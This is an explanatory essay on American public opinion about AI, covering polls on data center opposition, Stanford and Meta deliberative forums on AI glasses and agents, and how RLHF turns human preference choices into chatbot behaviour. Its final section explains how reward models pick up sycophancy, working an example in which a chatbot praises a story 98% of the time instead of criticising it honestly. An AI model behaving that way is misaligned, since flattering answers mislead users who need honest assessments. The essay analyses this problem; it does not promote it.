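It would be just as wrong to conclude that hardly anyone objects to the pace of AI development. The resident in the earlier example attended a hearing because she thought she had a one-in-a-hundred chance of changing the outcome. Someone considering a march against AI development might put that chance at one in a million. If she values the time it takes at $50, she will attend on this reasoning only if she expects AI to do her more than $50 million worth of harm. Many people who told pollsters that AI is moving too fast could therefore be sincere and still stay at home.

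### What does silence show?

An empty hearing room is good evidence of consent only if people knew about the hearing, could easily attend and thought attending might make a difference. In the invented town with 200 activists, suppose the project would hurt many people but only 1,000 ordinary residents, a tenth of the total, heard about the meeting. If five percent of those 1,000 attended, they and the activists would make a crowd of 250. A fairly harmless project would draw 300 if everyone had heard about the meeting. An official who didn't know how well the town had publicized the meeting would wrongly conclude from the smaller crowd that the harmful project was the less harmful one.

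People may also keep quiet because they expect to lose. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson compared two neighboring Indiana steel towns with badly polluted air. East Chicago adopted pollution controls in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. U.S. Steel dominated Gary, and Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power kept the issue off the agenda for years, with little need to lobby against controls. Residents of a town that gets much of its tax revenue from one large data center could keep quiet for the same reason.

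## Are data center disputes about AI or about the neighborhood?

A ballot records how people voted on a data center but not why. Some observers think residents object to living near a large industrial site because of its noise, water use and effect on electricity bills. Others think residents object to AI, and that a planning dispute is the only place where they can stop something.

Officials would respond differently to objections about the neighborhood than to objections about AI. A county can make a developer pay for its own power lines or build a sound barrier. It can't do much about fake videos or job losses, so a quieter building won't win over people who object for those reasons.

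The researcher Andy Masley argues that the backlash is about data centers themselves and what people believe about them. In his review of the polls, described in Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests*, he attributes it to local environmental and economic harms. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, disagrees. Speaking of people with no data center nearby, he told Bove (2026) that "what they oppose is AI," in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*.

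If Masley is right, a data center should be about as unpopular as a factory that people expect to do the same local harm, whatever its computers are used for. If Vila is right, people who like AI should mind data centers much less than other people do, and a data center that stores bank records should face less opposition than an identical one that trains AI models.

### Did people turn against AI or only against data centers?

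Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% of US adults in about four months of 2026, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. The earlier survey ended in March, and the later one questioned 1,320 citizens between June 16 and July 19. But the share who thought AI itself would have a bad effect on the country over ten years hardly changed, going from 42% in the spring to 39% in the summer, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

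Growing dislike of AI therefore can't explain the rise. People who already distrusted AI could still account for it if they had only just begun to associate AI with data centers.

Annenberg's figures on AI use are harder to square with Vila's view. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But 64% of nonusers and 60% of heavy users opposed a local data center. Suppose that use affects opposition only by changing what people expect from AI. We can then work out how much more likely someone who expects harm is to oppose a data center:

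(64 − 60) ÷ (0.54 − 0.29) = 16 percentage points

On that assumption, about 71% of people who expect harm from AI would oppose a local data center, compared with about 55% of everyone else. Pessimism about AI would add to the opposition, but most of that opposition would exist without it. The estimate is rough because a four-point difference between subgroups of this size could easily be chance.

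By contrast, *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) found that moderate and heavy AI users were 20% more supportive of local data centers than other people. The finding comes from a Caltech survey of 2,247 registered voters in December 2025. Respondents had just read about a data center that trained AI models, which may have brought their views on AI to mind, whereas Annenberg asked only about new data centers in the area. The surveys were also six months apart, so AI users may have turned against data centers in the meantime.

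### What changed in 2026?

In a Pew survey of 10,548 US adults in July and August, 35% had heard a lot about data centers, up from 25% in January, and 12% had never heard of them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*). Over the same months, the share who thought data centers mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%, and the share who thought them bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% to 49% (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*).

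Many people were forming an opinion for the first time. In January, about a quarter of adults hadn't heard of data centers or didn't answer. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in various areas* reports that another 17% to 27% said they weren't sure, depending on the topic. So between 43% and 53% had no opinion on any given effect. Kennedy reports that many were still unsure in the summer.

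Those who knew more were more hostile. In January, 67% of people who had heard a lot thought data centers were bad for energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers' impact are more negative*. If these two rates had stayed the same while awareness grew to its August level, the overall share would have been about

0.35 × 67% + 0.53 × 42% ≈ 46%

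The share rose twelve points, and greater awareness could account for about eight of them. This estimate assumes that newly aware people think like those who already knew about data centers. It also assumes that hearing about data centers makes people hostile, although people who are already hostile may also pay more attention to the news.

In polls of registered voters by the company Change Research, support for building data centers in the United States fell from 65% in March 2025 to 45% in December and about 36% in April 2026 (*Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, 2026). The company also asked voters about building them in their own area.

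| Registered voters who opposed building data centers | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the United States | 14% | 42% | 53% |
| In their local area | 26% | 52% | 65% |
| Near their home | 40% | 64% | 73–74% |

Voters have always been less willing to have a data center built locally than elsewhere in the country. But the gap was 12 points at both the start and the end of the period, while opposition to building them anywhere in the country rose by 39 points. If everyone who opposed data centers nationally in April 2026 also opposed them locally, about four in five local opponents didn't want them anywhere in the country.

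So most opponents aren't just trying to push the building into another town, but that doesn't mean AI is their reason. Someone who thinks the whole country is short of electricity and water can want fewer data centers everywhere, whether or not they run AI.

### Do people judge a data center like a factory?

In November 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for Stephen Ansolabehere, a professor of government at Harvard, who compared attitudes toward data centers and other industrial projects. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports the results on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, compared with 0.37 for petrochemical facilities, 0.57 for car factories and 0.61 for e-commerce warehouses.

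Respondents also judged how the facility would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, economic growth and quality of life. About two-thirds expected higher electricity prices, and nearly as many expected long-term jobs. The expected effect on quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor in predicting support. Ansolabehere concluded that people judge data centers as "a mix of benefits and burdens", like other large industrial projects.

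The importance of quality of life is less informative than it sounds, because asking whether a data center would make a place better to live in is almost the same as asking whether someone wants it there. The analysis also couldn't have identified AI as the reason, because none of the five factors was about AI.

Researchers at the University of Virginia reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2026, using a randomized survey experiment that compared data centers with distribution warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that people weighed the pros and cons of the other three facilities but used a data center proposal to pass judgment on the AI industry. The experiment is part of a series of studies that has collected more than 7,300 responses since June. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data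 Centers* (Cole, 2026) reports that data centers were less popular even than nuclear plants. The researchers attributed this to distrust of developers, large technology companies and the federal government rather than to fears about living near the site.

A randomized comparison can show that people treat data centers differently from other facilities, but it is harder to show that AI is the reason. A resident who thinks a developer will break its promise about groundwater distrusts the developer, but she is worried about water rather than AI. Cole also reports that people thought a data center would bring fewer local jobs and benefits than a warehouse, which is a reason to prefer the warehouse regardless of their views on AI.

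The Harvard and Virginia results probably differ partly because opinion worsened so quickly between their dates. By August 2026, data centers were far less popular than every other kind of building in a poll of 2,007 adults by Public First and ITIF, a technology think tank that wants more data centers built. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that supporters of a local warehouse outnumbered opponents by 21 points, while opponents of a local data center outnumbered supporters by 20.

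But three surveys taken within about six weeks of each other in late 2025 also disagreed. The Harvard percentages in this table come from Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026).

| Survey | Sample | How it presented the data center | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, November | 1,000 adults | As one of four industrial facilities | 40% | 32% |
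| Change Research, December | 1,520 registered voters | As something to build nationally, locally or near home | 36% | 52% |
| Caltech, December | 2,247 registered voters | After a description of the water and power used to train an AI model | Under 15% | Over 60% |

The Harvard and Caltech samples both came from YouGov's panel, yet opposition was nearly twice as high in Caltech's. Opinion can't have changed that much in a month, so the gap probably comes from how the questions were framed. Harvard's comparison with a petrochemical plant makes a data center seem fairly harmless, while Caltech's figure of 11.5 million gallons of water makes it seem wasteful.

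Both conclusions can be right. People can weigh a data center's benefits against its burdens, as Ansolabehere says, and count its contribution to AI as one of the burdens. The weight they give that burden depends on what the question brings to mind, and it was probably greater in the summer of 2026 than in November 2025.

### The reasons people give

Few opponents of AI data centers mention AI when they explain their position. In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed a local AI data center and 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In April, Gallup asked people to give their reasons in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, 22% quality of life, 20% the cost of living and 16% pollution. Only 14% expressed a negative view of AI in general, according to The Washington Times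 (2026).

People tend to answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* describes a May survey in which 1,000 people could choose any number of answers from a list. Fifty-nine percent would think about energy or water prices, 44% about job losses from AI or automation, and 37% about AI changing society for the worse. AI is evidently a common reason, though people seldom give it first.

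Some opponents may also choose the reasons most likely to work. A planning board can refuse a project because of its water use, but usually not because it will help train a chatbot, so a resident who fears AI has reason to object to the water use instead.

*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that physical harm can't be the main objection, because data centers are now less popular than coal plants, which raise the death rate nearby. But people react to the harm they expect, which may differ from the harm a building does. Someone who has heard that data centers empty wells and double electricity bills could prefer the coal plant without thinking about AI at all. Masley's argument is about these beliefs, and it doesn't require them to be true.

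### Does it matter what the computers are for?

Change Research tested whether mentioning AI affected opposition to data centers in its April 2026 survey. One version of the question said that data centers power technologies such as artificial intelligence, and the other said only that they store information and process data. Opposition nationally was 55% with the first version and 51% with the second. The wording made almost no difference to opposition to a local data center.

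This result is weaker evidence against Vila than it first appears, because after a year of headlines many people probably think of AI as soon as they hear "data center", even if the question leaves out the word "AI". Naming a different purpose for the data center is a better test. In the Public First poll, supporters of data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage outnumbered opponents by 18 points, while opponents were ahead by two points for data centers that train AI models.

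That 20-point swing is the best evidence that AI itself matters, but the question was about building more data centers in America, not nearby. Respondents may also have pictured a larger building that uses more resources when they heard about AI training. Public First's slides, *The opposition to data centers* (2026), show that people who think AI is bad for society are more negative about development in general, but that the gap between them and other people is far wider for data centers. The slides also show that resources are the public's top worry, and that water use matters more than permanent jobs when people choose which data center to build.

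Another approach is to ask people about the same data center under different AI rules. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reported on a survey of 1,007 likely voters. The share who would keep a data center out of their community fell from 57% with no AI-specific rules to 38% with AI safety rules attached. Such rules do nothing about noise or water, so they should not have changed the answers of people who cared only about the neighborhood.

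Yet the institute is an advocacy group, and other advocacy groups have also found that their own preferred remedies raise support. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, and its *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* found that support rose dramatically if the data center used renewable power. People may like a project better whenever it comes with a benefit. To find out which condition matters most, a pollster would have to offer several in the same survey and make people choose.

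These results suggest that a bare "oppose" overstates how many people would reject a data center on any terms. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) similarly summarizes earlier research as showing "conditional acceptance". In a Morning Consult poll of 2,202 registered voters in July, 42% thought data centers brought benefits but needed stronger rules, 29% wanted communities to limit their construction, and 14% wanted communities to support it. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) adds the first two figures and reports that 71% want stronger rules or limits. A developer could just as fairly add the first and last figures and report that 56% see benefits.

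### Do opponents live near one?

The headline of Bove's article says only 8% of opponents live near a data center. The figure comes from a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the advisory firm Milltown Partners. Bove also describes 8% as the share of all Americans who are sure a data center is near their home. If both descriptions are correct, opponents are just as likely as other Americans to know of one nearby.

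The 8% figure understates how many people live near a data center. Bove cites a Pew estimate that about 38% of Americans live within five miles of one, so many of them must not know it. Even a low figure wouldn't show that opponents are thinking about AI, because people can object to having something built nearby without living near one now, as most people who would object to a prison down the road do.

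More tellingly, Pew found that people who live near data centers think much the same of them as everyone else. If hostility came mainly from experience of noise and higher bills, neighbors should be the most hostile. Experience doesn't seem to win them over either. Zhang and Siddiki report in *Data centers' neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* that residents of northern Virginia have lived with data centers for years and still resist new ones. Most opinion about data centers seems to rest on what people have heard, which fits the growth in awareness during 2026.

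Some people would ban data centers in general but accept one near home, the opposite of the usual attitude. In March 2026, another Caltech survey asked 2,187 people about a national ban. Thirty-five percent supported it, 20% opposed it and 45% weren't sure. The researchers then asked those who hadn't supported it about a state ban, and those who didn't support that either about a county ban. In total, 52% supported a ban at one of the three levels. About 10% of the whole sample supported both one of these bans and a proposed data center in their own county (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026, *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*).

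Clark and colleagues think these people didn't realize that a wider ban would stop the data center in their county. If so, nearly one in five supporters of a ban misunderstood what they were supporting. But a few may have understood this and still wanted their own county to get the jobs if the country kept building data centers.

### Can money buy support?

Offering residents money might help show why they object to a data center. Some amount should make up for a household's lost money and sleep, but someone who thinks AI is wrong or dangerous might refuse any amount.

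In June 2026, the UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked more than 3,200 adults about a data center in their community. It then asked the 2,642 who didn't support it to imagine that the company was negotiating with local government over a one-time tax rebate for every resident, and to say how large a rebate would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% said it would take more than $1 million. Paying $10,000 to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million.

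Non-supporters made up about 83% of the sample. If half of them would accept $10,000 and existing supporters didn't change their minds, that payment would raise support from about 17% to 58%. About 18% of all adults were non-supporters who wanted more than $1 million.

These prices are probably too high. The rebate was hypothetical and the question described a company willing to negotiate, so respondents had a reason to start with a large demand. The differences between income groups are more useful than the amounts. The median request was $10,000 among people with household incomes below $75,000, $25,000 in the middle group and $50,000 among those above $150,000. People who needed the money less asked for more, as they would when selling a parking space. This suggests that many of them saw the data center as a cost that money could cover.

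However, accepting the money doesn't prove that a person's objection was local. Someone who worries about AI may reason that one data center won't change how the technology develops and that $10,000 would pay for a new roof.

Refusing compensation doesn't prove that residents object to AI, either. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository nearby. About 51% said yes. When the researchers added that the government would compensate them, only 25% said yes. Many had apparently been willing to accept the waste as a duty to their country, but were less willing to do it for pay. Some may also have inferred from the offer that the repository was dangerous. A generous offer from a data center developer could easily reduce support in the same way.

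The form of the payment may matter as much as its size. Data centers in Virginia already pay taxes that help fund schools, according to *Americans oppose AI data centres more than any building* (Stan, 2026). In 2023, 69% of the state's voters were comfortable with one opening where they lived. The Spokesman-Review reports that their support has since collapsed, even in regions far from the state's main cluster. Parents may never connect a better-funded school with the data center, but they see their electricity bills every month.

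## What changes when people deliberate about AI?

Most people's opinions about data centers rest on what they happen to have heard. A deliberative poll measures what people would think if they had heard more, including from people who disagree with them. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s and now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run several deliberative polls on AI.

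### The steps of a deliberative poll

*DeliberationBench* (2026) outlines the method, and *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works on Stanford's online platform. Each step is meant to correct a particular error.

1. **Sampling.** A polling firm recruits people who resemble the population, and the organizers pay them for their time. This reduces participation bias, because people who would never go to a public hearing may come if someone invites and pays them.
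2. **First survey.** Participants answer before they see any briefing material, so that the organizers have a baseline.
3. **Briefing.** Participants read arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks the text, so that people who lacked information don't get only one side's version.
4. **Small groups.** The organizers assign participants at random to groups of about 5 to 12, which makes it less likely that people will hear only from those who agree with them. Software manages the queue of speakers and limits each turn to 45 seconds, so that a few confident people can't do all the talking.
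5. **Questions to experts.** Each group drafts questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. The answers can fill gaps that the authors of the briefing didn't foresee.
6. **Second survey.** Participants answer the original questions again, individually. Nobody asks the group for a joint verdict, so nobody has to give in to reach one.
7. **Control group.** Other people answer both surveys without taking part. Their answers show how much opinion would have changed anyway, because of the news or because people answered the same questions twice.

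The effect of deliberation is the participants' change minus the controls' change. If support for a rule rises by 12 points among participants and 4 among controls, deliberation accounts for about 8.

California didn't sample participants when it consulted residents about AI in 2026, but opened its online program to everyone in the state. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for any harm they cause, protecting residents and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and regulating its use for safety. Most Californians may well agree, but a self-selected group's answers can't establish that. Consultations of this size also often rely on software to summarize comments, and Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*,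 warns that such summaries tend to lose uncommon views. Deliberative polls avoid that problem because their results are counts of answers to fixed questions, though someone still has to choose the questions.

### How much can a small sample show?

In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab gathered 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss Colorado's Consumer AI Act. The control groups had 273 and 67 people, respectively. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the act regulated algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not generative AI such as chatbots. Participants discussed the use of these algorithms in workplaces, healthcare and housing, as well as consumers' rights and companies' legal duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, one proposal in the act was to let people turned down by a high-risk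 system get a statement of reasons, correct errors and, if feasible, appeal to a human.

If about half of each group supports a proposal, the margin of error on the difference between participants and controls is

national: 1.96 × √(0.25/202 + 0.25/273) ≈ 9 points

Colorado: 1.96 × √(0.25/52 + 0.25/67) ≈ 18 points

If 65% of the Coloradans supported a proposal after deliberating, compared with 50% of the control group, the difference could still be due to chance.

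Change within the same group is easier to measure, because each person's second answer is compared with their own first one. Suppose 20% of the 202 national participants switch to supporting a proposal and 10% switch to opposing it. The margin on the ten-point gain is

1.96 × √((0.20 + 0.10 − 0.10²)/202) ≈ 7 points

With two separate samples of 202 people, the margin of error would be about 10 points. But the organizers still have to subtract the controls' change, which is also uncertain. If 10% of the controls switched in each direction, the margin of error on the effect of deliberation would be back to about 9 points.

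The act these people discussed never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, as Government Technology reports. In May they replaced it with a narrower law that mainly requires disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission has since suggested that federal law may override even the new version, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Participants' opinions on the act as a whole are now much less useful, but their opinions on a particular right, such as an appeal to a human, could still help with a future bill.

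### Changing a mind or making one up

In November 2025, Meta and the Stanford lab held a forum on AI glasses, which can record and analyze what is around the wearer. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports the results for 319 US participants. The last column of this table excludes people with no opinion, and their number fell sharply during the forum.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Change | Change among people with an opinion |
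|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user should control when the glasses process and capture | 72.5% | 85.5% | +13.0 | +6.6 |
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use the glasses there | 62.7% | 80.4% | +17.7 | +14.6 |
| People should decide for themselves in public | 59.2% | 67.9% | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Governments should decide how people use them in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | +7.3 | +4.8 |
| There should be no rules in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | −11.5 | −14.6 |

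Much of the increase in support for letting people decide for themselves in public seems to have come from people who had no opinion at first. But support for no rules in public fell further among people with an opinion than in the whole sample, so many of them must have changed their minds.

Participants' opinions also became more conditional on where AI glasses would be used. Before deliberating, 47% wanted no rules for using the glasses in private and 36% wanted none in public. Afterwards, the shares were 45% and 24%, so the gap grew from 11 percentage points to 21. An ordinary poll that asked whether AI glasses "should be regulated" would have missed this change.

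After deliberating, 68% thought people should decide for themselves in public, and 64.5% opposed having no rules there, so at least 32% held both opinions. They may have had social norms in mind rather than laws, because the proposal that people should decide for themselves mentioned norms. The results therefore don't show that people want legislation, and a legislator would need to ask about that before drafting any.

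The lab compared participants with controls only at the start, so some of these changes could come from answering the same questions twice.

Participants learned AI terms more readily than they learned how AI works. The share who could identify a correct description of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what an AI "hallucination" is rose from 38% to 55%. The share who could say how AI models learn rose only from 40% to 47%, and the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose from 12% to 13%. The final answers are therefore closer to what Americans would think after hearing the main arguments about AI glasses than to what they would think if they understood AI.

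### AI agents, and what the companies did next

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab also held its first Industry-Wide Forum that November. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the project. The forum's 503 participants, from the United States and India, discussed AI agents, which are systems that act for a user, for example by making a purchase. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to high-risk uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before it finalized anything.

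If asked only whether AI should handle people's money, many of the forum's participants would have said no. But they might accept an agent that prepares a payment and waits for their approval, so their objection is at least partly to losing control. People were cautious before the deliberation too. More than a thousand people surveyed for the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* were also wary of letting AI act independently on their behalf, and the organizers used that survey to prepare the forum.

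Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred agents that adapt to their culture by asking about it rather than guessing from their location or language. Neither Meta nor Stanford gives percentages in these summaries.

It is unclear whether the forum changed any product. Meta mentions no change in its summary, which it updated in March 2026. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". That may be true, but a result a company already agrees with is a poor test of whether it listens. A better test would be for each company to publish beforehand what it would do if participants rejected one of its plans. Stanford has announced another forum for 2026 with more companies, where they could try this.

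### Do people who deliberate warm to AI?

In all ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, participants became more positive about AI after deliberating. The share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose by about 1 point in South Africa and 12 points in Turkey. In the United States, it rose from 50% to 54% in 2023 and from 38% to 47% in 2025.

Better information may be one reason participants' views changed. Experience may be another, because some people tried a chatbot for the first time during the project. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of US participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3% during the 2023 forum. Participants may also have felt more favourable towards AI because they enjoyed the weekend.

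Participants remained critical of AI after deliberating. In 2023, the share of American and Spanish participants who agreed that chatbots repeat biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. In 2025, US participants became more positive about AI but turned against having no rules for AI glasses. These results give little support to the idea that people want rules for AI only because they don't know its benefits.

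Opinion changed more between the 2023 and 2025 forums than during a weekend of deliberation. Americans arrived at the 2025 forum about 12 points less positive than those who had arrived in 2023. Deliberation made the 2025 group 9 points more positive, which still left it less positive than the 2023 group had been before deliberating. However, the 2023 forum was about chatbots and the 2025 forum was about glasses.

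A citizens' jury is a small group that hears witnesses and reaches conclusions. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, describes two British juries of 18 people, each of which sat for five days. Jurors had to choose between more accurate AI systems and ones that could better explain their decisions. They generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients. For job recruitment and criminal justice, they thought explanations mattered at least as much as accuracy.

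Thirty-six people are too few to estimate what share of Britons would agree. But the juries had time to find out why the use mattered, which a questionnaire can easily miss. Like the Americans who discussed glasses and agents, the jurors wanted different rules for different uses. That agreement across countries, formats and organizers is better evidence than any single percentage.

### Who accepts the invitation?

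A deliberative poll takes far more time than a telephone survey, and most people decline. For Meta's 2023 forum, YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, all from panels they had chosen to join. A third were interested in taking part. The organizers invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 joined, fewer than one in ten of those interviewed.

Fishkin answers this criticism by checking whether participants resemble people who didn't take part, in their opinions as well as their age and education. At the 2025 forum on glasses, participants and controls began with significantly different opinions on only two proposals. In 2023, however, the organizers drew the controls from people who had also said they were interested, so comparing the two groups can't show how both differ from people who weren't interested.

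One figure suggests that the American participants differed a great deal from US adults as a whole. About 60% of them said in October 2023 that they had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, but Pew Research Center found four months later that only 23% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT. The difference in wording is hardly enough to explain that gap, and weighting by age, gender, race and education evidently didn't remove it.

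Having too many AI users in the sample skews the results more when users and nonusers disagree more. Suppose 60% of users and 40% of nonusers support a permissive rule. Support would be 52% in a sample that is 60% users, but about 45% in a population that is 23% users. Chang and colleagues found that nonusers were generally more cautious, so the forum probably overstated support for permissive rules. They also found that the two groups generally moved closer together as they deliberated, so the error was smaller in the second survey than in the first. Organizers could reduce it further by weighting for AI use.

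### Who writes the briefing, and who pays?

People who deliberate can weigh only the arguments they hear, so whoever writes the briefing could steer the result. Fishkin relies on advisers with different views to check the briefing and on competing experts to answer questions. For the Industry-Wide Forum, the advisers included academics and nonprofits such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. Most participants thought the process was fair, but 20% of US participants at the 2025 forum on glasses agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

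Participants may not notice that a briefing is slanted, so asking them whether it was balanced is a weak check. A stronger check would be to give half of the groups a briefing by an industry association and the other half a briefing by its critics. If both halves reached the same conclusions, it would matter little who wrote the briefing.

Sponsorship raises a similar concern. Malkin and Alnemr report in *Big Tech-Driven Deliberative Projects* that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned deliberative projects. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, and all four have many Meta users. Stanford still published results that were unwelcome to Meta. After deliberating, 73% of US participants opposed glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically choose what to capture, up from 55% before.

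The sponsor's influence over the agenda is harder to rule out. The proposals on AI glasses covered what the glasses should capture and who should set the rules, but not whether companies should sell them at all. Stanford's call for papers for a July 2026 symposium with industry leaders likewise invited strategies for overcoming "obstacles for AI adoption". That phrase misdescribes the choice of someone who has thought carefully about an AI product and decided not to use it.

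*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), calls for a citizens' assembly to take the agenda away from companies. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI developers and national governments. Citizens' assemblies are usually larger than juries and meet for longer, and their members write joint recommendations. Independence would deal with the problem of sponsorship, but somebody would still have to pay for the assembly, choose the experts and decide how to sample the world's population.

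### Persuasion or pressure?

Participants may adopt their group's opinion because they don't want to stand out. Fishkin guards against this with diverse groups and individual questionnaires. Goyal and colleagues, some of whom helped build Stanford's platform, looked for signs that people had really reconsidered their views in two Meta forums with more than 7,800 participants in total.

They used *Kendall's rank correlation*, which measures how far people stay in the same order when their ratings change. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If their ratings become 4, 5 and 6, they have kept their order and the correlation is 1. If the ratings become 6, 5 and 8, the first two people have swapped places, so two of the three pairs are still in order and one is reversed. The correlation is then (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

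Participants' first and second survey answers were less correlated than those of controls on 97% of questions in one forum and 93% in the other, so deliberation reshuffled opinions more than retaking the survey did. The researchers think people may have been reconsidering their positions rather than drifting toward the average.

But pressure within groups could have the same effect. If one person joins an enthusiastic group and another joins a skeptical one, each could conform to their group and the two could swap places. The most relevant evidence comes from a third event, in which 617 people from 38 US colleges and other postsecondary institutions discussed politics, climate and the economy in 116 groups. The more support people voiced for a proposal, the further their group moved toward it. Even those who said nothing on the topic moved, though less. The link was stronger when speakers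 gave better justifications, as we would expect from persuasion, but no stronger when they offered new information.

These correlations can't separate persuasion from pressure, but they suggest that a participant's final answer depends partly on which group they happened to join. This makes the sample less informative than its size implies. If the national deliberation on the Colorado act had groups of ten, and final answers within each group had a correlation of just 0.05, the margin of error would grow from 9 points to about 10.

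### Do the new opinions last?

Fishkin's best-known test of whether opinions last covered immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, but not AI. In September 2019, 523 Americans met in Dallas to discuss these issues (Bzdek 2026, *Can deliberation save democracy?*). Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed participants and a control group again about a year later, and found significant differences in how the two groups intended to vote (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*).

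Opinions that change during deliberation can partly shift back afterward. On one policy question, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found that support rose from 50% to 65% over a weekend and was 58% three months later. Among Republicans, it rose from 35% to 57% and then fell to 48%, so in both cases slightly more than half of the increase remained.

The figures from Meta's forums on chatbots and glasses come from surveys taken soon after the discussions, so they may overstate the change in opinion that would remain three months later. Changes in opinion about AI could also fade faster than changes in opinion about immigration, because people hear something new about AI almost every week. A government that wants to know whether a rule would keep its support should pay for a third, later survey before relying on the one taken just after the discussions.

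## Do people choose the AI behavior they say they want?

A deliberative poll can test a handful of proposals over a weekend, but a chatbot's developer has to decide how it should answer millions of different requests. Most of what developers know about people's wishes therefore comes from preference data, such as choices between two responses. Relying on these choices makes sense if people choose the behavior they say they want. If their choices differ from what they say, the developer has to decide which to trust.

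### How choices shape a model

Many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three steps.

1. People compare responses to the same request and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a *reward model*, a second AI model that gives each response a score. Training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices as well as possible.
3. The chatbot writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

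The third step is cheap because nobody has to rate the responses, but the chatbot can inherit any mistake in the reward model. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that reward models learn from millions of human judgments and can pick up biases such as *sycophancy*, which means flattering people and agreeing with them too readily.

The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

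Pr(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a short story. Response A praises it, and response B explains why the ending doesn't work. If 60% of raters choose the praise, the formula fits when

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

A gap this small can still change the chatbot a great deal. Developers usually train it to maximize its score minus a penalty for drifting from its original behavior. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best strategy multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.1, a chatbot that started with even odds would end up giving the praise about 58 times for every honest criticism, or 98% of the time, even though four raters in ten wanted the criticism. This value of β is only an illustration, and real training may stop well short of the best strategy.

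The formula also uses only the choice itself. Praise scores higher even if the people who chose it would have regretted it a month later, when an editor rejected the story. A hesitant rater's choice counts as much as a certain one's. These choices are also not quite what economists mean by revealed preferences, because a hired rater has no story to publish and loses nothing by choosing badly.

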